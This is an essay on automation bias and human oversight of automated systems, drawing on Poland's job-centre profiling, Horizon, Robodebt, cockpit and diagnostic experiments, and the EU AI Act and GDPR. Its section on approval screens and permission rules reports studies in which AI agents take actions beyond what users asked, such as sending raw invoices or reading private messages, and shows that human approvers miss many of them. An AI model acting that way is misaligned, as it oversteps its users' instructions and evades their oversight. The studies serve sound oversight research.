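From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry figure reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. However, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it.

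Profiling placed about a third of unemployed people in the third category, and they could not appeal. This category excluded them from the regular programmes and in practice left most of them without any support.

Counsellors had strong reasons to accept even a result they doubted, because they could save time and avoid attention by doing so. To change a result, they had to write a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

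The figure also misses some of the counsellors' disagreement with the software, because those who chose their answers to get the profile they wanted had no need to override it afterwards. Counsellors entered many of the answers the software used to calculate the profile, and the unemployed person could not see what they ticked. "Homeless" was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the main problem. Some made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic scoring would have been.

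HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes similar variety among clerks. Many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Automation bias could explain the first group, but so could the effort required to justify a change. A low override rate can therefore include both clerks who deferred to the computer and clerks who steered its output.

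An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the written justification and the warning for some counsellors while keeping the profiles the same. If changes rose to 10 per cent, the earlier rate was low mostly because of the justification and the warning. If they stayed below 1 per cent, the more likely explanations would be trust in the software, habit, lack of time and the possibility of adjusting the answers beforehand.

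The ministry also made some of the choices that people attributed to the computer. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) compared the algorithm with the law behind it and found discrepancies well beyond what was technically necessary. They traced these largely to the ministry and the employment services, not to programmers. A counsellor who overruled the software was also overruling the people who supervised the system. A later government withdrew the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds.

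### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and if a branch had less, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster liable. Software errors caused some of the shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in a single Act.

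Many of the sub-postmasters doubted the computer's figures from the start, so this was not simply a case of a whole country trusting a computer too much. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls he could not explain. When the Post Office sued him, the High Court held in 2007 that he had to show the accounts were wrong because he had signed them off. He lost, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

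A sub-postmaster's signature on the accounts was poor evidence that he or she accepted the figures, because sub-postmasters had to sign off their accounts to keep trading, and for years Horizon gave them no way to record a dispute on the system. Guilty pleas are equally hard to interpret, since an innocent person may reasonably plead guilty to a lesser charge if they expect the court to trust the computer's figures. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmaster in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence that she had stolen anything.

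Automation bias better explains the conduct of some of the investigators, lawyers and jurors. An investigator who took the shortfall as proof of theft, but could have asked Fujitsu for detailed records, relied on the computer's output instead of checking further. Jurors saw only the evidence the two sides presented, so their trust in Horizon was a bias only if that evidence gave them good reason to doubt the system.

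Bias cannot explain the conduct of people who knew about the errors. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, but the Post Office did not disclose this advice to those convicted until years later. Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, found in the first volume of his report in July 2025 that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that its data were accurate. It had a reputation, past convictions and recovered money to protect. Those who "should have known" may have been biased, careless or unwilling to ask, and their silence alone does not show which.

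The law then made Horizon harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained most of that evidence.

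The fact that most computers work most of the time is weak evidence about why a particular branch is short of money, so the presumption is less reasonable than it may sound. Suppose that in one year a bug creates a serious shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and sub-postmasters steal similar amounts in 20 others. Horizon is free of serious errors in 99.5 per cent of branches, yet it caused 50 of the 70 shortfalls. A court that reasons from the system's general reliability instead of the causes of shortfalls will wrongly suspect the sub-postmaster in most of these cases.

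In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. If prosecutors had to disclose a system's known faults and show that it was reliable for the purpose in question, some cases like these would fail even if jurors trusted computers as much as before. The burden of proof can therefore produce wrongful convictions even without bias, and can make the effects of bias much worse.

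### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, relied even less on anyone trusting a machine. The government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income from tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. It then calculated how much benefit the person should have received each fortnight and claimed back any excess.

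Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and spends the other half out of work and on benefits. Her annual income is A$20,800, or A$800 a fortnight on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$350 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It bills her for A$4,550, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

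Before Robodebt, the department relied much more on its own officers to obtain records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements themselves, sometimes from years earlier. If they did nothing, the department used their averaged income, so the average was a default in the strict sense.

Contesting a debt, like checking a payment, was financially worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeded the cost. If the debt is A$1,000 and collecting the evidence takes 15 hours that the recipient values at A$25 each, the cost is A$375, and contesting is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 37.5 per cent. Someone who has lost her payslips, or who assumes that the government must be right, may put her chance lower and pay. Both reasons lead to the same payment, although only the assumption could be an error of judgement.

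When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or 88 per cent, using debt collectors, deductions from benefits and people's tax refunds. Some of these people never decided to pay, so the 88 per cent figure does not show how many accepted even part of the debt.

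Automation bias also explains little of the officials' conduct. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that the debts were wrong and raised her concerns with the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued until late 2019. Ministers had promised large savings from it. When a tribunal rejected averaged debts in individual cases, the department did not appeal, so its defeats set no precedent and it kept billing other people.

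Some recipients did believe that they owed the money. They may have been deferring to a machine, but the letters came from a government department and did not clearly explain how it had calculated the debt. To find out whether the computer made a difference, researchers would need to show people the same unexplained debt, telling half of them that software had calculated it and the rest that an official had. If both groups believed it equally often, the department's authority would be a better explanation than automation bias.

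## Which remedies make people check

If a caseworker doesn't correct the software's mistakes, the right remedy depends on why. She may not notice that a claim needs attention, because the software didn't flag it. She may see a flag but never open the file. She may open the file and be unable to tell whether the software is right. Or she may spot the mistake and let it stand, because objecting would cause her too much trouble. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

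### Instructions, prompts and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies together in a second study for NASA, using the same simulated cockpit as her first. This time 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

Skitka told all the students that the aid could be wrong. She told one group that they could check its directives and a second group that they had to. She told a third group that they had to check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on screen with every directive.

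| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and learned about the two errors | 2.59 |

The lesson about errors reduced commission errors, though students who had it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. Skitka reports that these students did significantly better than both other groups, but judging by the spread of the scores, the gap between them and the students who simply had to check could easily be due to chance.

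No remedy had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A directive on the screen can remind a student of the lesson, but nothing reminds the student when the aid fails to announce an event. To catch that event, the student has to keep scanning the gauges while following the moving target.

The on-screen "Verify" and the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. With 48 crews of each type, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one error out of six, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. But two people monitoring independently should have done much better than one. If each missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, they would both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment would probably have detected a drop that large.

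The pairs evidently did not work as two independent monitors. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and each student may have counted on the other to watch the gauges. A second signature on a benefits decision could fail for the same reasons.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning takes fewer resources than training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of fictional tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The suggestion was wrong for ten of these, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI.

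In the first experiment, 175 students were told that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 per cent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students who had been told about its errors misclassified 13 per cent of the samples, compared with 20 per cent for those told how often it was correct and 29 per cent for those told nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

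The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and stage | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (198 people), with the AI | 17% | 30% | – |
| Second, after the AI was off | 14% | 28% | – |
| Third (243 people), with the AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
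| Third, after the AI was off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning helped in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this doesn't establish that the warning helped. Across the two experiments combined, while the AI was on, people misclassified about 24 per cent of these samples with the warning and 32 per cent without it.

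A warning may add little because people already know that the AI makes mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and the warning did not show which suggestions to doubt. Both groups could also see each sample in full, and people without the AI rarely got these samples wrong.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", since people in all these experiments kept making errors. But Skitka's lesson and the warning in the second tissue experiment suggest that instructions can sometimes reduce the bias.

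### Practising with failures

Warnings that change appearance can draw attention back to an alert, but they can't help with a fault that triggers no alert. People may learn to look for such faults by experiencing some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs.

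All the students learned that the aid could fail. During training, one group saw the aid miss two faults, while the other saw it work perfectly. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Error | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
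| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had experienced missed faults also made more requests for information while the aid was silent, 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group. After one missed fault during the test, the other group did about as well. A single failure on the job may therefore have the same effect as the training, but somebody has to discover it first, and by then it may have done harm.

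Practice with missed faults did not make students better at catching the wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four per cent of all students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look around more when it was silent.

In Meyer's terms, one kind of practice reduced reliance on silence and the other reduced compliance. A caseworker who practises finding unflagged duplicate claims may learn nothing about questioning flags, so her training should include both kinds of practice. The experiment had so few students that the size of these effects is uncertain. The students trained and took the test on the same day, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. In the 1993 gauge-monitoring experiment, people stayed alert when the automation's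 reliability kept changing, which suggests that people may need occasional reminders.

People who check can still accept a wrong answer. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to reject it.

### Why people miss rare targets

People can search every case and still miss errors because the errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

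One reason is that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target. The second change can be rational. Let *q* be the share of cases that contain a target, *H* the harm of a false alarm and *L* the loss from a miss. The best policy is to report a target when the evidence is at least

((1 − *q*) / *q*) × (*H* / *L*)

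times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a case without one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence has to favour a target by 1 to 1 when half the cases contain one, and by 99 to 1 when one in a hundred does. Missing more of the rare targets is then the price of avoiding a flood of false alarms. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for rare targets falls back to 1 to 1. Someone who still demands strong evidence is making a costly mistake.

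Some misses in such experiments are slips of the hand, because people who have answered "no" dozens of times may press the key before they have finished looking. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group found that the extra misses persisted in harder searches even with this option, so a "back" button is worth having but does not prevent all of them.

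Professionals miss rare targets too. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the cancers in the test images, compared with about 12 per cent when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

### Planting test cases

Airports make rare targets more common by using software that inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to report it, and the software then reveals that the image was a test. Screeners thus see more threats than real luggage contains and get feedback at once, and their managers can measure how many threats they detect.

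A benefits office could do the same with payments. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong and the office adds 20 fictional wrong ones, a caseworker who checks them all will see 30 errors in 1,020 payments, or about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The office must remove the fictional payments before any money goes out.

The office also learns what share of errors she catches, but a precise estimate requires many tests. If she finds 12 of the 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If she finds 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent.

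These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. The online workers who checked emissions figures were much better at catching swapped digits than misapplied reporting rules. An office that plants only simple mistakes will overestimate how well its caseworkers catch errors.

Planting more targets can also increase false alarms, because people become more willing to report one. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a real threat. Suppose also that planting test images of threats raises screeners' detection rate from 70 to 93 per cent, but raises the share of harmless bags they search by hand from 1 to 5 per cent. They would search about 1,700 more bags for each additional threat they find. That much extra searching may be reasonable when looking for bombs, but not when looking for small overpayments.

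Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. An inserted image may have unnaturally sharp edges, or the same fictional claimant may turn up every month. The measured detection rate then rises while real errors still get through. An office can guard against this by building tests from past errors, changing the details and retiring each test after a few uses. It should also recheck a random sample of real cases. If caseworkers find 90 per cent of planted errors but only half of the real errors found in the recheck, the tests are too easy or too familiar.

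The office can run tests without punishing anyone for the results. Caseworkers have less reason to warn one another about the tests if the office uses the results to decide how much time each file needs than if it uses them to discipline staff.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A caseworker who sees the label "suspect" before she opens a file can confirm it without reading the file. If she has to record her own decision before she sees the label, she must read the file or guess.

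Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by having 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other two, they had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these three designs than when the suggestion appeared straight away with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that reduced overreliance most. Because the main result pools all three designs, it supports making advice harder to accept at once more strongly than having people decide first.

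Ujué Agudo, Karlos Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the timing of AI advice more directly by asking participants to judge fictional defendants. Incorrect advice reduced participants' accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after.

But people who commit to an answer first may also reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

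Whether deciding first helps therefore depends on how well people handle disagreements. Suppose the software is right about 95 per cent of claims, the caseworker is right about 85 per cent, and they make their errors independently. In 1,000 claims, they will disagree about 185. The software will be right in about 143 of these and she in about 43 (the figures are rounded). If she keeps her own answer in half of each group, she will correct about 21 of the software's errors and introduce about 71 of her own. To do better than the software alone, she has to keep her answer more than three times as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

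Deciding first also takes time on every claim, including the great majority on which she and the software agree. An office could save some of this time by hiding the advice on only a random tenth of claims until she has decided. This would directly protect only those claims, but it would show how often she and the software disagree when she hasn't seen its advice.

### Explanations that help people judge

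An explanation could help a caseworker who has looked at the file but cannot tell whether the software is right, though it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers compared each person's initial judgement with their final answer after seeing the AI's advice. About half the participants also saw a chart showing which features of the car had influenced the AI. Altered data made the AI wrong half the time, so its advice was no better than chance.

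On average, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. The AI was wrong about only six cars, so when people had first judged a car correctly and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer at least one time in six.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations make the AI's reasoning seem clearer, which has two opposing effects. It helps people reject wrong advice, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel that it bears more responsibility. The second effect was larger in their statistical model, so people who found the AI more transparent made more wrong switches overall.

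This is weak evidence that explanations increase wrong switches. The researchers varied whether people saw explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI. People persuaded by its advice may have rated it as more transparent afterwards. The correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 more wrong switches per person over the twelve cars. With 200 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

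The experiment does not show that explanations helped either, since they had almost no relationship with right switches. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check. "Income pattern: high influence" shows a caseworker what affected the score but gives her nothing to compare with the file, so it may only raise her confidence in the software. If she reads "The claimant reported £400 for March, but the employer reported £900", she knows which two documents to open. Under the earlier rule, this makes a check more worthwhile, because she can do it with less effort and is more likely to find an error.

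### Accountability and the cost of objecting

A caseworker who recognises a mistake may still confirm it if objecting takes time or attracts a manager's attention. If she is held accountable for the result, she bears more of the loss from an error, which gives her a reason to check and to object.

Experiments with students suggest that holding people accountable can help. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

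By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied how accountable professional pilots were for their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

Being held accountable by a researcher can make a bigger difference to students in a laboratory, who normally answer to nobody, than to pilots, who already answer for the safety of their passengers and may be little affected. The finding about feeling accountable came from an analysis after the experiment, and it may have arisen because careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. If so, telling others to feel responsible would not make them careful.

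It also matters which decisions people have to justify. Poland's job-centre counsellors had to explain a profile only if they changed it, so they could avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the software. Suppose a caseworker overrules the software on 10 of 100 flagged cases and spends ten minutes justifying each of those decisions. If her office instead asked her to justify ten of the 100 decisions, chosen at random, she would spend the same 100 minutes, but agreeing with the software would no longer save her work. She would also have to explain some of her confirmations, which is hard without having read the file. The experiments with students and pilots did not test this arrangement, but it removes one reason not to object.

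### Approval screens for AI agents

Two studies from 2026 compared ways of asking people to approve an AI agent's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) looked at actions that seem harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even someone who reads the request carefully could not tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

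Eighty volunteers, split evenly among four screens, each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen described the action briefly, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoices.

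| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 s |
| Instruction and log | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 s |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more of the information needed to judge them. It is less certain that organising this information helps. People with the fourth screen were somewhat quicker than people with the log and, after adjustment, approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

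The fuller screens also took longer and led people to refuse more safe requests. If 5 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people responded as they did in the study, replacing the brief description with the fourth screen would stop about 1.5 more unsafe actions. It would also block about 58 more safe ones and take nearly five more hours. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. An agent could show the fuller screen only for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone else.

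### Rules set in advance

People might avoid routine approval by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

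One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including setting rules |
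|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 60% | 18 | 142 s |
| Model reviews first | 54% | 10 | 120 s |
| Own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from people who approved each action remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with the model's review did not. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they felt they understood what was happening, and the other groups' total time did not differ reliably from that of people who set rules.

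The rules gave little protection because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. People then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

The approval rate is high partly because people who chose "never" were not asked. But if we count every unrequested action, including those a rule blocked or allowed automatically, 60 per cent still went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve each action. People may have assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed their own rules, but Yan did not test this.

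Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. After the model removed eight harmless actions, seven of the ten remaining prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 for people who were asked about every action. Yet people approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions after the model's review and 40 per cent without it. Those who saw fewer prompts did not know that a larger share concerned unrequested actions, and they got no feedback that could have shown them.

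Some approvals may have been reasonable. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88 per cent of the people asked to approve each action agreed, probably because they found it useful. Preference explains other approvals less well. People who had set rules received 56 prompts about unrequested actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

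Only 10 of the 35 people who set rules chose "never", although it would have blocked all the unrequested reading of private information without stopping anything the user had asked for. The 35 had to choose before they knew what the agent would try to do. Yan recommends showing people examples of the requests that each rule would block or send back to them, which might help them choose. A further experiment could test whether people who see these examples choose "never" more often, and whether they then block more unrequested actions without losing help they want.

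## What the law asks of human overseers

A benefits office that knows which remedies work still has to decide whether to pay for them, but the law limits that choice. The EU's AI Act requires the suppliers and users of certain systems to arrange human oversight, and data protection law gives people rights against decisions made without real human involvement.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, and its Article 14 applies to the high-risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring, exam scoring and CV-sorting as examples of that class. Annex III, the law's list of high-risk uses, also includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. It generally doesn't cover a bank's fraud filter, because the entry on credit scoring exempts systems for detecting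 financial fraud.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. The point comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's text as amended to July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A caseworker who confirms flags without reading them is arguably misusing the software in a way any provider could foresee.

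Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
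| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it errs more often on irregular incomes, and notice if its errors increase |
| (b) | Remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much | Know that they may confirm a flag without weighing the file |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know how many "high risk" claims turn out to involve a wrong payment |
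| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Clear a flag |
| (e) | Interrupt it safely | Halt the scoring |

Point (b) uses the term "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, including algorithm aversion. They suggest that legislators may have worried less about people wrongly rejecting good advice than about machines gaining control of decisions.

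The definition in point (b) covers relying on an output "automatically", which can be sensible if the output is usually right and checking takes a lot of work. It also fits commission errors better than omission errors. When the software fails to flag a bad claim, the caseworker may see no output to make her wary, so protection against omissions depends more on the monitoring in point (a). Point (d) lets her override the output but gives her no reason to do so, and Poland's job-centre counsellors rarely used the same power.

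Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. But if EU or national lawmakers consider the two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do particular harm.

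### Who carries each duty, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* places duties on deployers, but neither it nor Article 14 places any on the caseworker herself. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

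This division of duties fits the causes of automation bias poorly. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, but they control only the design and the instructions. The deployer sets the caseload, but Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers share the duty as far as they control the causes. This reading is reasonable, though a deployer could reply that legislators would have stated a shared duty if they had intended one.

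These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the AI systems listed in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

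The Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a benefits office that bought its software in 2026 and left it unchanged could wait four years. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

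### How anyone would prove a breach

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot satisfy point (b) just by adding a paragraph to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and an untested warning may have no effect. The mixed results of the tissue-sample warnings support their argument.

The stricter reading is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision does not prove bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials and look for decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit the requirement.

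Sometimes people disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaches the provider's standard. With so few candidates, the overseer may still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law need not accept that standard. It would then be hard to say that automation bias had led the overseer to the wrong decision.

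A technical standard may make compliance easier to test. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The public could comment on the draft until October 2026. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A supplier can test its screen on volunteers, but the results will be weak evidence of how a caseworker with twice the planned number of files will use it.

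### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

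An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign each decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that regulators do not accept a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency,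 which could, would not count as having made a decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that this can be true even when the lender's employee has real power to decide differently. They conclude that an organisation can meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26 and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22.

The Court's test is whether the decision-maker draws strongly on the score, which can happen without automation bias. A loan officer who follows the score almost every time because he knows it is more accurate than his own judgement may be making the best decisions available, but he is still drawing strongly on it. His decisions can therefore count as automated in law, which gives applicants rights even if nobody made a mistake. The Court set no percentage above which following a score becomes drawing strongly on it.

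### The British test

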